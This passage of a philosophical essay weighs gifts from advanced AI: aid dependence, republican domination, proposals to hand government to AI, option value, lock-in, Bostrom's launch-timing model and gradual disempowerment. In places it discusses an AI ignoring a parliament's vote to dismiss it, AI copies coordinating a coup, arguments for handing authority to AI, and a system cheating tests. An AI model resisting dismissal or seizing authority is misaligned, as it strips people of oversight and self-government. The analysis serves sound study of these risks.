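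Other differences make gifts from AI more dangerous. Aid donors compete, so a recipient that dislikes one donor's terms can try another. Botswana could turn down projects partly because it could ask other donors. Competition between donors has also protected bad governments, including dictators who played the two sides in the Cold War against each other. But a country with only one possible giver would find it much harder to refuse. If several companies or states offered comparable AI systems, the country would be closer to Botswana's position, although its ministries might again have too many offers to deal with.

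Donors are also no cleverer than the people they deal with. Moi understood the diplomats pressing him well enough to give them some of what they wanted and wait. Goldsmith found that outsiders had little influence over African politics even where they controlled resources worth 10% or 20% of national income, and concluded that these states "are not puppets". There were perhaps 40,000 foreign experts in all of Africa at the time. A superintelligence could run as millions of copies and understand a country's politics better than its own politicians do. A corrupt president would find it much harder to cheat a superintelligence with good aims, but the limits on donors' influence might not restrain one with bad aims at all.

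Foreign aid costs taxpayers money, so they tend to want it to end, even if the agencies that distribute it would like to continue. Ending aid can be disastrous for recipients, as it was in 2025, but the prospect also gives them a reason to prepare. An AI that needs almost no resources to help may never have a reason to stop. The recipient would then have to set its own deadline for learning to manage alone, which is hard to keep when the help is good.

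Learning to manage without AI help could also be much harder than learning to manage without aid. South Korea replaced aid with exports, and Botswana replaced it largely with diamonds. Both had something the rest of the world would pay for. If AI systems made everything better and more cheaply than people could, a country might have nothing to sell, and then even good planning would not end its dependence on the help.

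The argument about tax would also become stronger. The highest average level of aid in Bräutigam and Knack's sample was 53% of national income, in Guinea-Bissau, and even there the government needed people to work as clerks and soldiers. A government that got both its income and its administration from the AI might need nothing from its citizens. No study of aid covers anything like this, so we can learn little about it from the small effects in the table. One precaution would be to pay the income directly to each adult and make the government ask for some of it back in taxes. As long as officials couldn't take the money before it reached people, they would have to justify their spending to taxpayers.

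## Domination: living under a kind superior

Paying the income directly to each adult would protect people from their officials, but not from the AI, which could still halve the payments or stop them for anyone it disliked. Some philosophers think the recipients would be unfree even if the AI never did this or wanted to, because it could interfere in their lives whenever it chose.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to superintelligence. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that computers might keep us as pets "if we're lucky". A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but can stop it at any time. Sparrow thinks people under a friendly superintelligence would likewise have their freedom only as long as it allowed.

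### Pettit's definition

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived a view of freedom that he traced to the Roman republic. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices "on an arbitrary basis". Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the party doing it to consider the interests or opinions of the people affected.

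A tax inspector takes people's money, but she doesn't dominate them if the law fixes the amount and they can appeal. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora's husband dotes on her and lets her do nearly anything she likes. Pettit still thinks she is unfree, because the law and customs of the time let her husband change his mind.

Many philosophers hold instead that people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing things. Pettit's best argument against this view is that it implies a slave could become free by flattering his master into letting him do whatever he wants, which seems absurd. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the slave is less free than he looks, because he can't both do as he likes and stop flattering his master. If they are right, an AI that was kind to people whether or not they flattered it could leave them free.

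Sparrow's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their choices.
2. A superintelligence would have such power over everyone.
3. Kindness would affect how it used this power, but would not take the power away.
4. So people who lived under even a friendly superintelligence would be unfree.

He takes the second premise from the people who worry about making AI friendly. They worry because they expect a superintelligence to defeat any attempt to restrain it. If people could reliably restrain it, the premise would be false, although whoever held the controls might then dominate everyone else.

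Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the ruler has to give reasons and the people can stop the ruler when those reasons don't convince them. A friendly AI that asked people what they wanted and then carried it out, like a civil servant, wouldn't meet this condition if it consulted them only by choice, because it could also choose to stop.

Pettit suggests a simple test for domination: whether people can look each other in the eye without bowing and scraping. Sparrow thinks nobody could do this with a superintelligence. People would try to please it in case its attitude changed, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it would react. These habits might fade if the AI treated rude and polite people alike for fifty years. But the argument doesn't depend on anyone being afraid. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Nora is cheerful for most of the first act even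 though her husband has power over her.

### An AI that never wants to do harm

Suppose an AI's builders could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He argues that the AI could still do harm if it wanted to, so people would remain at its mercy. To be free, they would need an AI that could not act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and is unsure whether a machine with fixed desires would count as an agent at all. Fixing its motives would also be risky, because the builders might get them slightly wrong.

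The risk of making a mistake permanent is a good reason for caution, but it concerns harm, not freedom. The claim that the AI could do harm if it wanted to is less persuasive. A woman could poison her husband's dinner if she wanted to, yet he eats it every night without feeling that he lives at her mercy. Pettit could answer that the law protects the husband, whereas only a superintelligence's own character protects people from it. But laws work only because police officers and judges are willing to enforce them, so the husband's safety also depends on what other people want, though on many people rather than one.

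### Critics of Pettit

In a 2008 essay, Kramer imagines a gentle giant, a man far stronger and cleverer than anyone else in his community. He could rule the others, but he hates the idea and goes off to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant's neighbours are no less free because of him, since he is so unlikely to interfere. This seems right, but perhaps only because the giant has left. If he stayed in the village, ran the granary and decided who could build a house, some of the villagers would mind, however gentle he was.

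*The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny's book about objections to hierarchy, raises a more general problem. Any five of your neighbours could overpower you if they agreed to. If the possibility of interference makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free, and no constitution can help, because the police could join in too. Counting only likely interference avoids this result, but then a reliably kind ruler is no threat to freedom. Kolodny thinks people who complain of domination are really objecting to inferiority, to having another person set above them.

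A defender of Pettit can answer that five neighbours who have agreed on nothing aren't yet a group that can dominate anyone. This answer works unusually well for AI, because the difficulty of organising a conspiracy helps protect free countries, and copies of one system might organise one easily. Suppose a coup needs ten officers, each with a 10% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is one in ten billion. If ten copies of the same AI hold those posts, they will probably all decide the same way, so the chance is close to 10%.

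On Kolodny's own account, people object to being below another person. They may therefore have no such complaint about a machine that isn't a person, just as they have none about the weather, but they would still have one against any people who directed it. Oddly, this would make an AI that obeyed one company's board worse in this respect than one that obeyed nobody, though a court might find the board easier to control.

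### Whether refusing reduces the giver's power

Suppose that Sparrow is right, and that a friendly superintelligence already exists and offers a country the dementia pill. If the country refuses, the patients die, and the AI can still do everything to the country that it could do before. The AI's power comes from its own abilities, so refusing the pill makes nobody freer.

The argument therefore counts mainly against building a superintelligence, which is Sparrow's own conclusion. He wants anyone who takes the risk seriously to "think again about the wisdom of researching AI at all". Not building one is also a kind of refusal, and it would mean that some people die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured sooner than narrower AI tools. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps accept being an AI's pets in some circumstances, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

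Refusing a gift makes more difference while the AI's power is limited, as it is today. Domination comes in degrees under Pettit's definition, so a gift can increase it by giving the AI a new way to interfere, removing a check on the AI, or letting it interfere in more of people's choices. If the five gifts have no hidden faults, they differ greatly in how much they would increase domination.

| Gift | What the giver could do that it couldn't do before |
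|---|---|
| Proof | Nothing |
| Drug | Nothing, once the formula is public |
| Implant | Alter or switch off one person's memory |
| Income | Cut off a household, or all of them |
| Administration | Decide who gets a permit, a benefit or a tax bill |

With the implant, the income and the administration, a high exit cost would also make people slower to object.

Some gifts reduce the giver's power. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how AI systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure this autumn, and how their disclosure became part of an urgent effort to improve security. Once engineers repair a flaw, nobody can use it to break in, including the AI that found it. Claude's proofs that certain libraries can't crash also reduce its power, because a checker confirms them without anyone having to trust Claude. A country that refused such help for fear of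 domination would be more vulnerable to it.

A defence that the AI runs as a service can increase the AI's power over the country it protects. If the AI guards the power grid against hackers, for example, the country has no protection against the AI itself. A small state with a hostile neighbour might still accept AI-run missile defences because it would rather be dominated by a kind AI than by a cruel neighbour. It would do better with designs for defences that its own army could build and operate, if it had time to build them.

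Gifts can also spread power among more people. In *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He admires the hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted small, cheap computers instead of IBM's giant machines, and whose movement led to the Apple II. He admits that AI is going the other way, towards ever larger systems and data centres. By his standard, a model that a country can run on its own computers is a better gift than access to a stronger one in someone else's data centre.

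Spreading powerful AI also spreads the means of doing harm. Barak, who works on AI safety, accepts that the risks are real. But he points out that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period too, and people later judged that the threat had not justified the loss of freedom. The comparison is limited, because one spy could not start a pandemic. His argument is stronger for sharing defences and ordinary assistants than for sharing everything.

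### Government as the gift

The biggest thing an AI could offer is to govern. In *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), the essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea of accepting that offer. He distinguishes two views, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. Successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. Handoverists, whose view Alexander finds plausible, put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best.

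He offers five versions, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh puts them in that order on a scale that starts with human control today. "Night watchman" is a traditional name for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Alexander seems to favour the God version, in which people would first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned and then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

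Rule by a kind superior is most attractive if a state is just a provider of services, such as safety, roads and courts. People switch to a better electricity company without feeling that they have lost their freedom. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reports a similar argument about cars. Its supporters say that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less. They also think that if an AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases and preventing disasters, it is irrational or even unethical to keep it from taking control.

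But customers can leave an electricity company, and they mostly agree about what they want from it. A state also has to settle disputes about aims, such as those between voters who want higher taxes to pay for pensions and voters who want lower taxes.

An AI might also be better at settling these disputes. Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing off to philosophically reflective AIs because they would be more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly and less likely to commit moral atrocities. Handing off could disenfranchise humans, but Forethought argues that the present course would disenfranchise far more beings, because people may create digital minds and give them no say. One way to hand off would be to give AIs basic political rights.

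If digital minds can suffer, the reply gives people a reason to care about them, but not a reason for people to give up their own say in government. In a country with 50 million human voters and 200 million AI voters, the AIs would cast 80% of the votes. A legislature can protect a group without giving it a permanent majority, as it does for children, who can't vote.

### Consent and self-determination

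Teslo asks what democracy would mean under a godlike AI, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Her rough impression, after only about three weeks in San Francisco, is that 30 to 40% of people who work on AI safety outside the big AI companies support some version of handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls the idea extremely unpopular with the general public.

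Zhou states his objection as "I do not consent". He thinks every person and every group is a coalition of conflicting wills, so there is no single human will for an AI to carry out. Any permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

No existing government has everyone's consent either. People who lose an election still have to obey the winners' laws, and they accept this partly because the winners must face the voters again in a few years. Zhou's objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent handover than against a temporary one. If 80% of a country's voters chose to let an AI govern for five years, and could choose again at the end, they would have consented about as much as voters ever do. But they could not consent for other countries, which is a serious problem if the AI would arrange the whole world.

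### Whether handover is inevitable

Some people expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this the "silent consensus" of the AI industry and says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his October lecture rejecting it. He argued that if believers had heard five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would have predicted far more joblessness and loss of human control than has happened. He conceded that he could be wrong, and said that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, many basic principles of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

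Ball's evidence is encouraging about the next few years but weaker about a superintelligence. People have kept their jobs and offices partly because today's AI systems still need them, and a superintelligence might not. Ball was giving his own views, though OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* contains a similar principle, that human institutions "should retain primacy in the direction of world affairs".

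In late November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" and had suggested in a 2024 essay that AI systems might one day distribute resources among people. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they made worse decisions.

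Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios, which published Mills' report, stood by it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams does not believe the denial, citing Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

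Amodei's remarks are more consistent with his denial than his critics acknowledge. If an AI decides when a car should brake, a parliament can still ban the car. Deciding how much money each person gets is much closer to governing, but he offered this idea as one possibility among several and said he was very uncertain.

His rivals have mostly supported human control in public. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk, however, still expects humans to become "like pet Labradors". Mills adds that some AI leaders fear talk of handover is feeding a public backlash, so they have a commercial as well as a principled reason to reject it.

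Mowshowitz complains that the opponents have no workable alternative to handover. In his view, most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have nothing better to offer than vague talk of democracy. He discusses a newer proposal from Barak, in which people use AI to monitor and control other AI systems. Aligned systems would stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones from endangering the world. This would require a limit on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad as handover, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

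People can reasonably reject a bad plan before they have a good one, as a patient can refuse a dangerous operation when there is no other treatment. Not building a superintelligence is also a real alternative, though hard to carry out. Aguirre's Tool AI is an attempt to keep many of the benefits of superintelligence without building it. Mowshowitz's complaint is fairer when aimed at people who want to build a superintelligence and also promise that humans will stay in charge, because they owe everyone an explanation of how humans would do so.

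### The administration, with and without a power to dismiss it

In the fifth case, an AI administers a country and parliament may dismiss it at any time. Suppose people make 10 million benefit claims a year. The civil service used to refuse 4% of them wrongly, and the AI wrongly refuses 1%, so there are 300,000 fewer wrongful refusals a year.

The old system may also have dominated people. An applicant who has to flatter or bribe a clerk to get a permit is subject to his whims in the way Pettit describes. An AI that applied published rules to everybody would free her from the clerk. In a country with corrupt officials, concern about domination could therefore be a reason to accept the AI's administration.

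But the AI might replace many small masters with one big one. To prevent this, people need to be able to challenge its decisions and sometimes win. A man whose claim it has refused needs a court that can examine the reasons and order a payment. The power to dismiss the whole system is little use to him on his own. He also has no real appeal if the judges only ask the same AI whether it made a mistake.

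Parliament needs the power of dismissal for broader problems, such as an AI that keeps reading the law in ways voters dislike. In the fifth case, parliament legally has this power. But after ten years few officials remember how to do the work, so dismissing the AI could leave the country unable to pay pensions within days. Ministers who know this will not press the AI very hard. Parliament can safely dismiss the AI only if trained staff or another supplier are ready to take over.

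Sparrow could object that a superintelligence could ignore the vote, so even a well-prepared parliament would have only as much power as the AI allowed. That may be true of a superintelligence. With weaker systems, the country can make defiance harder by using AIs from different developers for the tax office, the police and the courts. No system could then keep itself in office by its own decision alone, though several might still agree to defy the vote together.

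Now suppose the AI offers to administer the country permanently, on condition that parliament gives up the power to dismiss it. The AI might have an honest reason, since voters could remove it for a wise but unpopular decision, like a tax on meat. Say they would wrongly dismiss it once every 20 years and take two years to bring it back. The country would be without it a tenth of the time, causing an average of 30,000 more wrongful refusals a year. The other 270,000 people would benefit even if parliament kept its power. Giving up that power would therefore add only a ninth to the country's gain, and would leave no way to remove an administration that went wrong. The country should accept the administration and turn down the condition.

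A fixed term would reduce the risk of a hasty dismissal. Many countries appoint central bankers for several years at a time, so that a government can't sack them for raising interest rates just before an election. An AI administration could have a similar term, with early dismissal for serious misconduct and a vote at the end on whether to keep it.

The choice is harder if people are dying and only a ruler they can't remove could save them. Suppose a civil war kills 200,000 people a year, and an AI offers to end it by taking over the government. The people in the war zone already live at the mercy of armed men, so refusing would preserve little of their freedom. They should probably accept, but they should also ask the AI to agree to a vote once the fighting has stopped. If it won't agree, they have a reason to doubt that it is kind.

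## Gifts that cannot be returned, and the value of waiting

If the AI that ended the civil war never allowed a vote, the country's grandchildren would live under a ruler they had not chosen and could not remove. This would be a lock-in, a state of affairs that later people cannot in practice undo. The risk of lock-in gives people a reason to hold back even when they expect a gift to be good:

1. Some gifts have effects that nobody can undo.
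2. People often learn more about a gift as time passes.
3. Someone who waits can still accept later, but someone who has accepted such a gift can't go back and refuse it.
4. So people should sometimes turn down, for now, a gift that they expect to be good.

The second premise is false if a delay would teach people nothing. The third is false for anyone who dies during the delay, because death is as permanent as any effect a gift could have.

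### Permanent effects and expensive ones

*What is lock-in?* lists several definitions. Under one, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. This seems too broad, because people might keep a good cure for centuries while remaining free to give it up. The physicist Jess Riedel's definition requires a single AI decision-maker at the top of the world order, with values that never change. That seems too narrow, since one country could be stuck with an AI government while its neighbours were free.

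Few gifts are permanent in every respect. Nobody can unpublish the formula for the dementia pill, but any patient can stop taking the pill. A country that dismissed its AI administration might struggle for years to pay pensions on time, but it could train new officials. According to *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far people could undo them. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide to the economics of such decisions, gives the example of an ancient forest that farmers have cleared. A new forest may grow back that looks much the same but has a different ecology.

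When giving up an AI would do very serious harm, a society can be effectively locked in to keeping it. If dismissing the AI would cut off food to half the population, parliament would never do it, even if the law allowed it.

### What a year of waiting is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out when people should postpone an irreversible choice, and Claude Henry reached a similar result that year. The OECD explains the idea with a forest that people could clear for farming. They know what the crops would be worth, but not what the forest is worth, since its plants might contain valuable genetic information. If they clear it now, they can't change their minds. If they leave it for now, they can still clear it once they know more. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation compares clearing the forest today with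 preserving it for ever, and so overlooks the choice to wait. Option value is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. (Environmental economists call this version of it quasi-option value.)

Suppose an irreversible gift has an 80% chance of being worth +100 and a 20% chance of being worth −300. Waiting a year would reduce the good outcome to 90, because people would go without the gift for that year.

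| Choice | If the gift is good (80%) | If the gift is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept now | +100 | −300 | +20 |
| Wait, find out which it is, then decide | +90 | 0 | +72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then accept | +90 | −300 | +12 |

If the year reveals whether the gift is good, waiting avoids an average loss of 60 and gives up 8, so it is worth 52 more than accepting at once. People should accept at once if the year reveals nothing, because waiting then gives up 8 for no benefit.

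A year of study will rarely settle the matter. Suppose it would expose a fraction *c* of bad gifts and never raise a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 12 + 60*c*, which is more than 20 if *c* is above about 13%. Even a mediocre test can justify a year's delay when the possible loss is this large. If the value of the good outcome fell by a tenth each year, people could wait up to 13 years for a definite answer and still do better than by accepting at once.

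The result changes if people can return the gift. Suppose they accept it now, discover within the year whether it is bad, and, if so, return it with a loss of *r*. Accepting is then worth 80 − 0.2*r*, which is better than waiting whenever *r* is below 40. People should therefore often accept a gift they can return, even at a loss, and learn about it by using it.

It is hard to say how much option value matters in practice, and the OECD found few attempts to measure it. In a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, it justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. But in a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for committing before they could learn more was over 75% of what they would pay on average.

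Arrow and Fisher's result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. When people can choose how much of something to take, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour taking less. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that real exceptions are rare, partly because taking less isn't always the more flexible choice. For example, a hospital that buys extra beds before an epidemic has more ways to respond to what it learns.

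### How AI could make arrangements last

Rulers have often meant their governments to last forever, but rulers die and their successors want different things. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove this cause of change. An institution could store its aims digitally in many places and correct any copy that differed from the rest. It could put new questions to an AI that knew exactly what the founders had wanted. They conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume that people can build AI systems that reliably pursue the aims they are given, and that no outside power can overthrow the institution.

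The same technology could protect later people's choices. An AI whose one permanent aim was to hold a free election every five years would let voters change everything except the elections. So whether people have a working way to revise an arrangement matters more than how long it lasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, which could happen even while they stay alive and prosperous. People who delegate decisions to AI but can still replace it are not permanently disempowered in this sense.

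Lock-in could also happen unintentionally. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI models learn beliefs from human writing and repeat them to users, whose own writing then passes them on to later models. This loop could entrench false beliefs. The team reproduced the effect in simulations. In records of ChatGPT conversations, they found that the variety of ideas fell suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. This is weak evidence of lock-in, because people may have started using the new versions for different tasks.

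If Qiu and colleagues are right, though, waiting could be worth less than it seems. A country might spend a year debating a gift while most of its citizens asked the giver's own AI what to think. They would end the year more confident, but they might not have learned much.

### What waiting cost in breast screening

A recent Swedish trial of AI in breast screening shows how long careful waiting can take. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists using AI with the usual practice of two radiologists reading each scan without it. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 105,915 women took part, and the last joined in December 2022. The Lancet published the main results in January 2026, just over three years later.

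With AI support, radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women either way. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a larger gain for women with extremely dense breasts, from 60% to 71.1%.

Suppose the women in a country's screening programme develop 10,000 breast cancers a year. AI support would find about 670 more of them at screening, so a country that waited three years for the trial's results would have found about 2,000 cancers later than it could have. The trial didn't measure how many deaths earlier detection would prevent. The number would be fewer than 2,000, because some of these women would have done just as well with a later diagnosis, and screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm.

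Waiting did teach doctors something. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1, a difference that could just about have been chance. This was reassuring, but the software might still have been missing the more dangerous cancers, which would appear before a woman's next screening. Doctors had to wait to see how many did. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without. The difference may be chance, but AI support was evidently no worse.

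A hospital can switch this software off, so option value was never a strong reason to wait for the final results. A health service could have introduced the software in some regions after the first analysis, kept counting cancers, and gone back to two radiologists if the results got worse. Some women would have been harmed if the software had turned out badly, but waiting also meant that others missed earlier diagnoses. The trial itself was a partial acceptance, since half the women had AI support from the start.

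### When to launch a superintelligence

People may be unable to switch off a superintelligence, so the argument for waiting should be much stronger here. Some writers compare building one to playing Russian roulette. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead compares it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths.

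His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

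Even with 1,400 years to gain, it would be foolish to launch at a risk of 90% if a few years of research could reduce it to 10%. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait. In this model, the wait that gives people the longest lives on average is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. It gives these waits, in years:

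| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die. After nine years the risk is about 19%, and another year of waiting would remove only about 2 points, which is less than the share of people who would die, so it is time to launch. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, waiting would reduce it too little to justify the deaths. A fall of 90% a year would remove most of the risk in the first year, so a short wait would be enough.

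The model overstates the harm of a short delay. In it, 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people with 40 years left to live won't die in the next five. With a more realistic death rate, many of the waits in the table would be considerably longer.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is usually to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it and use it to help them. He also models a policy that depends on test results. If the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk, then a single pass lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%. Launching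 after good results and waiting after bad ones therefore does better than any fixed launch date, as long as the system can't recognise the test and cheat.

The value of waiting depends on how much safety research achieves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that limits the monthly risk of catastrophe but, because of a rival, can delay AI development by only a year. In the main scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, this would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If the research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and the regulator would have to give up either the limit or the deadline. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. A pause in which the company used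 its computers only to serve customers would produce no new safety knowledge.

A pause can also do harm. Bostrom warns that the work might move to less careful developers, or that computers might keep improving during the pause and make AI advance dangerously fast once it ended. A temporary pause might also never end, in which case the refusal becomes a lock-in too. He compares this to someone who means to go swimming but always finds the water too cold today. If the people in charge are never very old or ill, they will have a reason to wait another decade each time the pause is due to end.

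### Present deaths and later generations

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper reckless. One of his complaints is that it counts only people alive today. Bostrom says so openly and leaves future generations for later work, but Haggstrom holds him responsible for choosing to answer this question first. A commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, expects people to repeat the paper's conclusion without its restrictions. The reply is that the interests of existing people are one part of a fuller view and worth studying separately.

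Counting only people alive today makes a large difference. Suppose 620 million people die during a ten-year delay, and a superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, and each death is equally bad, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by about 8 percentage points. If another 72 billion people will be born if humanity survives, and they count equally, a reduction of 0.8 points is enough. People disagree about whether someone who is never born has lost anything, so they can reach opposite conclusions from the same forecasts.

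Haggstrom also thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom partly allows for this in a version of the model where each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. The best waiting times in that version are longer, but not dramatically so. Haggstrom's stronger objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. That seems reasonable for a launch that could kill everyone, because people who disagree can't opt out. The same requirement would be far too strict for the dementia pill, which each patient can accept or refuse.

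Unborn people can't vote on any of this, and their freedom to choose is harder to weigh than their lives. Patients who die lose every choice they would have made, so later people's choices shouldn't automatically come first. Each generation limits the next in many ways, such as where it builds cities, and nobody thinks this is always wrong, but taking away a later generation's power to change its own government is much worse.

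Usually people can have the cure without giving up that power. They have to choose only if the giver makes surrendering the power a condition of the cure. Suppose an AI offered the pill only to a country that made the AI its permanent ruler. If the country refused, two million people might die before researchers found their own cure, as in the earlier dementia example. The country could still reasonably refuse, because those deaths, though terrible, would end when the researchers succeeded, while the AI's rule would never end.

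### Trials, expiry dates and partial acceptance

A trial period lets people learn about a gift while using it. This works if they can return the gift and its faults show up before the trial ends. It doesn't work for robots that spread by themselves, since even a small trial could let them spread everywhere.

As with the memory implant, people who are already ill can go first when faults may take years to appear. A patient who will die of dementia within two years risks little from a side effect that takes ten years to appear. Doctors could give her the pill now and offer it later to people in their fifties who have only a raised risk of the disease. Nobody would have to die while doctors studied the long-term effects, as long as the pill could harm only those who took it.

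Expiry dates suit continuing services, such as the AI administration, but renewal can become a habit. In 2001 the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set several to expire at the end of 2005. Congress then renewed them repeatedly, and some lapsed only in 2020. The pressure to renew an AI administration would be much greater if the country had no trained staff or other supplier to replace it.

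Refusals should have expiry dates too. A government that bans the dementia pill until it knows more should say what it is trying to find out and when it expects to know. The ban might last two years, while doctors re-examine the 40,000 patients from the first trial, and then lapse unless the government can explain what it would learn from another two years.

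## Many small acceptances, and the difficulty of refusing together

A country could carefully judge each capability it is offered, accept only the good ones, and still lose control of its future. Its reviewers would decide whether each capability was worth having without considering what happens once AI does most of the country's work.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen even if no AI system ever tried to take power. Unlike a deliberate handover, gradual disempowerment is something nobody decides on. Their argument goes roughly like this:

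1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work.
2. AI can do the work instead, so these systems stop needing people.
3. Competition rewards companies and governments that replace people, and drives out those that don't.
4. When people lose influence in one system, they find it harder to defend their influence in the others.
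5. So people could lose nearly all their influence, perhaps for good, through steps that each seemed sensible.

### What people get for being needed

Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Employers pay people because they need their work, and companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, people would lose those wages, and strikes would fail because employers could replace the strikers at once.

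Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and police. A general who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, perhaps because they have relatives in the crowd. An army of machines would remove that worry. Kulveit and colleagues also think that many states built schools and extended the vote because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

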